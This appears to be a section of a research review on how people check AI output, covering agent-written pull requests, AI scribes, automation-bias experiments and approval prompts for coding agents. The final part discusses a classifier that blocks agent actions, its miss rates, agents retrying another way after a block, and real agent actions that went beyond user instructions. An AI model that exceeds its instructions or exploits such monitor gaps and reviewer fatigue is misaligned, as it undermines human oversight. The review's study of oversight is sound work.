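Public projects record who opened, reviewed and merged each pull request, so researchers can compare agent-written requests with human-written ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent-written and 1,130 human-written requests that aimed to improve software performance, up to June 2026. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written and 6,618 human-written requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced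 how review changed over time.

| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Merged, performance changes only | 54.4% | 73.3% | Peng and colleagues |
| Merged without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Merged requests that the submitter merged | 77.5% | 57.6% | Yoshioka and colleagues |
| Examined only by the developer behind the request | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
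| Change in the odds of merging with each reviewer comment | −2.8% | +2.7% | Yoshioka and colleagues |

Agents' requests have a lower merge rate in both direct comparisons, though He and colleagues found no significant difference inside their company. The rate also varies widely between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that, in the Python projects it studied up to November 2025, maintainers had merged 90 percent of the closed requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38 percent of those from Devin. Developers may give these agents different tasks, so these rates aren't a ranking of their ability.

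None of these merge rates can be used as u in the time account. Developers discard some drafts before opening a pull request, which makes the merge rate too high. A project may also reject a usable change because someone else has already solved the problem. When submitters merge their own pull requests, there may have been no independent judgement of the change.

The number of comments is also hard to interpret. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra comment was associated with higher odds of merging for human-written pull requests and lower odds for agent-written ones. A plausible explanation is that people discuss a colleague's work when it interests them, but discuss an agent's work at length usually because it needs correcting. These are correlations, though, so harder changes may also simply attract more comments.

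Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than human-written ones. This doesn't show that they take little effort to review, because time to merge leaves out the requests that nobody merged. Suppose an agent opens ten requests. Six are trivial, and a maintainer reads each for five minutes and merges it within an hour of its being opened. She spends two hours on each of the other four before rejecting it. The typical time to merge is under an hour, but she has spent 510 minutes in total, or 85 for every merged request. If she also reads ten human-written requests for 20 minutes each and merges nine of them the next day, those take longer to merge but require only about 22 minutes of her time per merged request.

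Even for merged pull requests, the time from opening to merging doesn't show how long people spent checking the code. A request may sit untouched for a week and then take two minutes to approve, or it may merge within minutes because the developer checked it carefully before opening it. Agents may also get more of the small, routine changes that would merge quickly whoever wrote them.

This helps explain why He and colleagues found slower merging where Agarwal and colleagues found faster merging. The company study measured time from the first human review and compared work by the same author, adjusting for size. The public data mix different authors and kinds of work. AI-written requests also drew more human comments in the company but less discussion in public projects.

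The studies disagree most about how much work gets no review. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent-written requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14 percent by early 2026. At the company, the share of all requests without human review rose over a similar period. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0 percent of merged requests by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI and other requests, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. This suggests that the gap has more to do with who submits AI-written code than with how reviewers treat it.

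Some of this depends on definitions. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result could count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice alone determines whether agents' requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that much AI-written code enters projects without a second person reading it, but it does not establish a general figure for how much, or a single trend.

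### Can AI reviewers take over the work?

AI may be able to check code as well as write it. In the time account, an AI reviewer could raise u by catching faults before a person sees the draft, or lower r by letting the person read less. But its comments also take time to read, and faster feedback may encourage people to submit more.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied how GitHub's Copilot Reviewer affects maintainers' workload. The tool comments on pull requests, but a person decides whether to merge them. The study followed 689 maintainers who started using it and 1,902 who didn't, in 3,937 Python projects, from March 2024 to February 2026. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and left about 14 percent more comments on each.

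Human-written requests jumped in the first month, then eventually fell below the level in the comparison group. Requests from bot accounts kept rising. Human-written requests also became smaller, with about 14 percent fewer added lines, so the amount to read grew less than the number of requests did.

Xu and colleagues then looked at how quickly requests merged, this time including those that hadn't merged by the end. Compared with all requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, maintainers were about 4 percent more likely at any given moment to merge a human-written request that it had reviewed, and 21.5 percent less likely to merge a bot request that it had reviewed. The second figure doesn't show that Copilot slows down bot requests, because they may have merged more slowly anyway.

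The results also provide little evidence about coding agents, because most of the bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they produced 1.7 percent of all requests. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. A further check, which allows for maintainers switching the tool on and off, gives weaker support than the paper claims. The paper marks the rise in human-written requests in this check as highly significant, but the estimate (0.216) is smaller than its standard error (0.234).

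The evidence that AI reviewers increase maintainers' work is suggestive at best, but this study gives no sign that they reduced it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review kept work moving because many requests no longer waited for a person. Whether that is a real saving depends on which errors the software misses and whether a human reviewer would have caught them.

### Time spent on AI-drafted medical notes

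Doctors face a similar trade-off with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of working, with about 24,000 consultations in each group.

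Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time in their notes than the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 to 17.2 percent less. For DAX the reduction was 1.7 percent, with an interval from 9.4 percent less to 5.9 percent more, so the trial found no clear effect. These averages include all the physicians assigned to each scribe, but physicians used the scribes in only about 30 to 34 percent of visits, and about 15 percent of physicians never used theirs. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, and notes for those visits normally take about as long as notes for other visits, it would have reduced note time in those visits by closer to 30 percent.

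Physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts, and Lobentanzer argues that checking for these used up part of the time saved. That is plausible, but the trial measured total time in notes and didn't separate checking from writing.

Measuring time in notes can also miss work that moves elsewhere. Microsoft had advertised that DAX saved an average of five minutes per consultation. Lobentanzer also describes a non-randomised study of 99 clinicians in which documentation time fell with DAX by about 46 seconds per patient, from 5.3 minutes, while time spent on records after hours rose.

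Workers may not notice how much time they save. In another study, of 252 physicians, 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions were not associated overall with changes in their recorded time.

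## When do human reviewers rely too much or too little on AI output?

Review is worth the time it takes only if reviewers can tell good output from bad. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system flags nothing, without enough independent checking.

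The idea comes from research on aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews grew complacent and imperfect automated guidance impaired their decisions. The article cites Skitka and colleagues, who argue that people who have an automated cue try less hard to find other information.

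*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that follow from relying too much on a system. People make errors of commission when they adopt wrong output without evaluating it critically, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning makes the first kind of error, and one who misses a real fire because no warning came on makes the second.

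Complacency means watching a system too little because one expects it to work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. On this account, a complacent reviewer needn't be lazy. A travel clerk who has found one error in her last 200 bookings has good reason to attend to other work, but she is then likely to miss the next error.

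### How to measure reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. An evaluator needs both rates, because a reviewer can bring under-reliance to zero by accepting every suggestion, or over-reliance to zero by rejecting every one.

In the travel desk formula, d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, so the over-reliance rate is 1 − d. The under-reliance rate is at least r, the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. It can be higher than r because a clerk who rejects a good booking may replace it with another good one, which wastes time but causes no error.

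A better model can produce a worse result if reviewers trust it more. In this invented example, reviewers leave all right output alone:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Output that is right | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong output that reviewers accept | 40% | 85% |
| Errors that get through | 10% × 40% = 4.0% | 5% × 85% = 4.25% |

The new model makes half as many errors, but that benefit disappears if the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept doubles from 40 to 80 percent. If they accept 85 percent, slightly more errors get through than before, even though the benchmark score is five points higher.

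Under-reliance can reverse this conclusion. Suppose reviewers distrust the old model so much that they change 2 percent of its right outputs to wrong ones, but do this to only 0.5 percent of the new model's. The total error rates are then 5.8 percent for the old model and about 4.7 percent for the new one, so the new model is better.

Measuring over-reliance also requires a baseline, because people often make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but physicians saw them only in a randomly selected subset. When the main suggestion was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched it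 in 55.8 percent of cases where the physician could see it and 38.8 percent where it was hidden.

Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the whole 55.8 percent would have looked like over-reliance. The estimated effect of seeing the wrong suggestion was only 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in matching errors to a large increase.

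### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that used a simulated AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

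| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were affected less, but the effect didn't disappear. The table compares radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right with their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The table doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without AI.

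Sánchez also reports a small eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. Measuring only how often readers accept false alarms would miss this kind of harm.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of 44 physicians using ChatGPT-4o, which they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which might be expected to protect them from relying too much on AI output. One group could consult unmodified suggestions on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six. Nobody had to use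 the advice.

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) reports that physicians in the group with the planted errors were 14 percentage points less accurate than the comparison group. It describes the comparison group as unassisted, but Sánchez and the trial's abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describe it as receiving advice without the errors. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to errors in AI advice after this course, but it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

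People may respond similarly to bad advice from any source they respect. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

#### Numerical estimates and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right without AI changed to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice. In 29 assessments, an expert corrected a wrong answer. Average performance still improved, presumably because many estimates moved closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right.

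The 7 percent rate is similar to the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies that used the same measure, but it isn't comparable to the radiologists' figures because its denominator includes all assessments, even those where the AI was right. The rate among wrong AI estimates must therefore be higher. However, experts may change their minds after two weeks even without advice, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

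For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners in a study of cancer risk gave an AI system's advice a weight of about 0.54. In a related statistical model of Rosbach and colleagues' own data, the AI estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement, so a high weight isn't necessarily over-reliance.

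The experts had a time limit on half of the images. The 38 harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the answers they led to were further from the truth, and experts relied more on the AI overall. This matters for the overloaded reviewers described earlier, who have to either let the queue grow or spend less time on each case.

#### A larger experiment with online workers

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all right or all wrong, and four of the other seven were wrong. The researchers also varied whether participants had to correct any figure they flagged, and whether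 the most accurate 10 percent would earn a bonus.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures clearly affected performance on the remaining seven. The second result is evidence against the idea that a few early successes win people over, though three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind.

Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. Among the participants who had answered a survey about them a week before the task, those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else associated with scepticism may explain part of the difference.

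### Doctors who trusted an AI too little and too much

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both too much and too little reliance on AI output in the same group of physicians. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered every question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

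Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over the 736 decisions. Chanda and colleagues studied how physicians used the advice by looking at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician alone | CORA | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

Physicians therefore failed to benefit from right advice 61 times, and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. They missed more right answers through under-reliance than through false reliance, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance.

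The counts also imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, which is more often than the physicians were right with its help. Physicians would have reached 94 percent if they had followed CORA whenever only it was right and kept their own answer whenever only they were right. The questions came from existing benchmarks, and the underlying model may have been trained on some of them, so CORA's lead might be smaller on new cases.

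The citations had a strong association with what physicians did:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after being wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Looking for support in CORA's sources is a sensible strategy. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. The strategy fails when a source seems to support a wrong answer, which led physicians to abandon right answers in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, though, and the supporting sources were not assigned at random. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may also have read its sources more generously.

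### When good advice makes little difference

A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) is a well-known example of people gaining little from a strong model. Fifty physicians worked on written cases with conventional resources, and one group also had GPT-4. Sánchez reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one.

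GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. After adjustment, that was 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30 points. The physicians would apparently have gained much more if they had adopted its answers.

The trial didn't measure why the advantage was lost, so under-reliance is only one possible explanation. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have written poor prompts and never received the correct suggestion, much as members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms. Encouraging physicians to trust the AI would help only if they were dismissing correct suggestions. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the saved conversations.

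GPT-4 is now an old model, and results for physicians have varied since. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a later trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but made them slower. Physicians using GPT-4 in that trial did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. People can also rely too little on advice they did not ask for, as clinicians in a Kenyan trial did when they disregarded valid alerts.

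### Do the proposed remedies work?

Telling reviewers to reject more AI output can reduce over-reliance, but they will then also reject more correct output. Remedies that help reviewers tell correct output from incorrect output are more valuable because they can reduce both kinds of error. Studies of remedies should therefore report how often reviewers accept incorrect output and how often they reject correct output.

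#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Every physician in the CORA study answered before seeing the system's advice, but they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the system was wrong. Answering first may make it easier to notice a disagreement and think about it, but the study can't show whether it reduced over-reliance, because no group saw the advice first.

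In a randomised trial, Everett and colleagues (2026) compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to Bokov and colleagues, physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not automatically beat the AI alone. This supports either order as a way of helping physicians, but it doesn't establish that deciding before they see the AI's opinion protects them from wrong advice.

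A reviewer who decides first spends the full h minutes doing the work by hand and then s + r minutes on set-up and review. This can't save her any time, so it has to be justified by better decisions. It also lets evaluators compare her first and final answers and calculate both over-reliance and under-reliance wherever the right answer later becomes known.

#### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer, but it could also make that answer more convincing. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. They also cite Umerenkov and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained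 errors.

Part of the problem is that many explanations are produced after the prediction and don't describe how the system reached it. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The CORA study suggests that cited sources have a similar weakness, even though readers can check them. Reviewers need a way to discover that an answer is wrong, and a fluent justification often doesn't provide one.

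#### Making verification easy

Sánchez gives a plausible reason why AI has helped doctors find growths in the bowel more than it has helped them with open-ended diagnosis. A marker on an image directs the doctor to one place, which a quick look may be enough to check, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis may require the doctor to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez treats this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits other evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

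Beck and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern too. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of cases where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds by looking at the table. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. This comparison is between different errors, not different displays of the same error, so it is weaker evidence for changing an interface than a direct test would be.

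Another approach is to reduce the work that follows a rejection. When participants had to correct the figures they rejected, they flagged fewer as wrong. Beck and colleagues present this as a danger and suggest having different people judge and correct the figures. But the requirement also led participants to reject fewer figures that were right. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Splitting the job therefore makes most sense where an accepted error does much more harm than a needless correction.

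#### Planted errors

An organisation can measure over-reliance by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers accept. Real errors are harder to use for this when the system is good. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, 1,000 cases contain only about 20 errors, and someone has to find them all to calculate the rate. If reviewers accept eight of the 20, the estimated rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 61 percent. If they accept 80 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 33 to 47 percent.

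Beck and colleagues propose planting errors throughout a task to see whether people detect them, and adjusting the task accordingly. They haven't tested whether this keeps reviewers more alert, so the evidence better supports using planted errors to measure how carefully people review than to make them more careful. The results can still overstate reviewers' care if the planted errors are easier to spot than the system's own, or if reviewers know about the test and check harder while it lasts. The organisation must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. A similar test could show whether people approve an agent's actions out of habit.

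### From laboratory error rates to everyday work

To study the effects of wrong advice, researchers use far more of it than most working systems produce. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases for one group, and four of the seven scored figures in Beck and colleagues' study were wrong. These experiments show that people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many errors will get through in a hospital or an office.

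The number of errors reviewers make depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists' behaviour stayed the same, they would rate about 62 percent of mammograms correctly if 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, and about 79 percent if 2 percent were wrong. But people who rarely meet an error may check less and then accept a larger share of the wrong suggestions. Real consequences for patients may also make them more careful than they were in an experiment. The rate at which reviewers accept wrong suggestions in a laboratory can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in practice.

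The AI's error rate also affects which reviewers look best. For example, a sceptical reviewer might accept 30 percent of wrong suggestions and reject 20 percent of right ones, while a trusting reviewer might accept 50 percent of wrong suggestions and reject 10 percent of right ones.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptical reviewer's mistakes | Trusting reviewer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
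| Four in seven, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment | 26% | 33% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 12% |

Sceptical reviewers do better when most of the AI's suggestions are wrong and worse when most are right. Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics were more accurate is therefore a poor reason to choose them for a highly accurate system, unless accepting a wrong suggestion does much more damage than rejecting a good one.

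Over-reliance appears less harmful in a trial with a more realistic AI error rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3 percent. Compared with their diagnoses without assistance, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The researchers classed 12 of the 32 as harm from adopting an AI error. That is one for every ten wrong AI predictions, but pathologists may have accepted AI errors more often, because the count excludes cases where they would have made the same mistake alone.

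Automation bias also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for over-reliance in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Specialists read each report for about 15 seconds. If they were copying from the reports, their notes might differ from those for patients who hadn't used PreA. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell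 the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance (an F1 score, which combines two measures of classification accuracy, of 0.57, with P = 0.81).

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence against a large change in what they wrote, but weaker evidence against copying. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7 percent of the cases the researchers compared, and most of the remaining notes had no entry to compare. When a report contains what the specialist would have written anyway, copying it does not change the note. A classifier could also easily miss a few copied mistakes among hundreds of notes. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have had to identify the reports that were wrong and compare how often specialists made the same mistakes with and without those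 reports.

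## How do permissions and approval prompts change the result?

A clerk can correct a finished booking before anyone travels, but an agent also acts while it works, for example by deleting files or sending messages. A check of the finished work may miss these actions or come too late to undo them. Organisations therefore limit what an agent can do and make it ask a person before certain actions. A permission effect is a change in results caused by these limits and approvals, which can change what the agent can access, how often it interrupts the person working with it, and which tasks people give it.

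### Different access in the test and at work

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with three permission levels. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project folders but needs confirmation to write elsewhere or submit a job. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. Benchmark runs usually resemble autopilot, because nobody is there to confirm each step.

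Suppose a coding agent solves 80 of 100 test tasks with full internet access. Thirty of the tasks require a download, and it solves 24 of those. A bank that blocks downloads might get only 56 successes. The number could be higher if the agent finds another way to do some of the blocked tasks, or lower if it wastes its budget on failed downloads in tasks that don't need them. The bank can't work this out from the original score, so it has to rerun the tasks under its own restrictions.

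A score from a restricted test can understate how well an agent will perform in a workplace that gives it more access. An agent that fails in a sealed environment may succeed once it can read the company's documentation. It can also do more damage at work, where deleting the wrong file may destroy a customer's records rather than just fail a test task.

Developers commonly restrict coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents and found that 53 percent restricted the agent's access and 63 percent required approval or a warning before risky actions. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 61.7 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never give it administrator rights.

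The same permission rules can produce different results depending on whether someone is available to answer prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting of its coding agent in which a classifier (a second language model) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, the program ends instead. A task could therefore fail in an unattended benchmark but succeed when a developer is there to answer.

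### Interruptions

Approval prompts add a term to the time account for checking AI output. If the agent asks k times and each answer takes c minutes, then on average

time with AI = s + r + k·c + (1 − u)·h

In the earlier example, a team saved 16 minutes on a 60-minute report when 60 percent of outputs were usable. Answering thirty prompts at 20 seconds each would take 10 minutes and reduce the saving to 6 minutes. A benchmark run without prompts has k = 0, so its result leaves out this time. Prompts can also delay the work by far more than the time it takes to answer them. If a prompt appears just after the user has gone into an hour-long meeting, the work arrives an hour late.

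Counting only the seconds spent clicking also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. When prompts keep coming, users may stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

### Which tasks people hand over

Looser permissions can lower an agent's success rate while making it more useful. Suppose a developer who has to approve every command gives the agent 20 small fixes, and it completes 18. Once it can run overnight without her approval, she also gives it 10 long jobs, and it completes 5. Its success rate falls from 90 to 77 percent, but she gets 23 finished tasks instead of 18. A benchmark can't show this change because its tasks are fixed.

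The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data that fit this pattern. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Possible reasons why agents now work more independently include more ambitious tasks, growing trust and better products.

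How much autonomy an agent gets also depends heavily on the person using it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1 percent. Two teams doing similar work with the same agent may therefore give it very different amounts of autonomy.

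### Anthropic's data on approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the largest set of figures on this subject. It reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97 percent of the requested commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 percent of them. Plans also give users more to disagree with, since users may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach. The approval rate also covers only actions that still trigger a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

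#### The planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

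The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the automated check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. These testers would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check.

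The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the setting may have affected it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose and less reason to read carefully. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier for the classifier to catch than borderline ones. The study was more realistic than most experiments on automation bias in that each tester saw only one planted danger among many ordinary requests.

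The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on.

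#### The missing rate of needless blocks

A catch rate, like an over-reliance rate, means little on its own. It has to be compared with the share of harmless actions that were also stopped, which Anthropic doesn't report for the testers or auto mode in this study. Real users reject only 3 percent of all prompts, so they must rarely refuse harmless actions, but the testers may have behaved differently.

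Anthropic's earlier post reports that auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own employees. Even a rate this low can produce more needless blocks than useful ones. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous and auto mode caught eight of them, it would also block about 40 harmless actions. Anthropic says a needless block usually leads to just one retry, as the agent looks for another way, so this many needless blocks may be acceptable.

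The 0.4 percent can't simply be paired with the 89 percent, because they come from different versions and different kinds of action. The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses has varied widely between tests:

| Test set | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial data leaks, earlier version | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Commands in the tester study | 11% |
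| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions, earlier version | 17% |

The last set is the closest to ordinary work, but it has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement on having no checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

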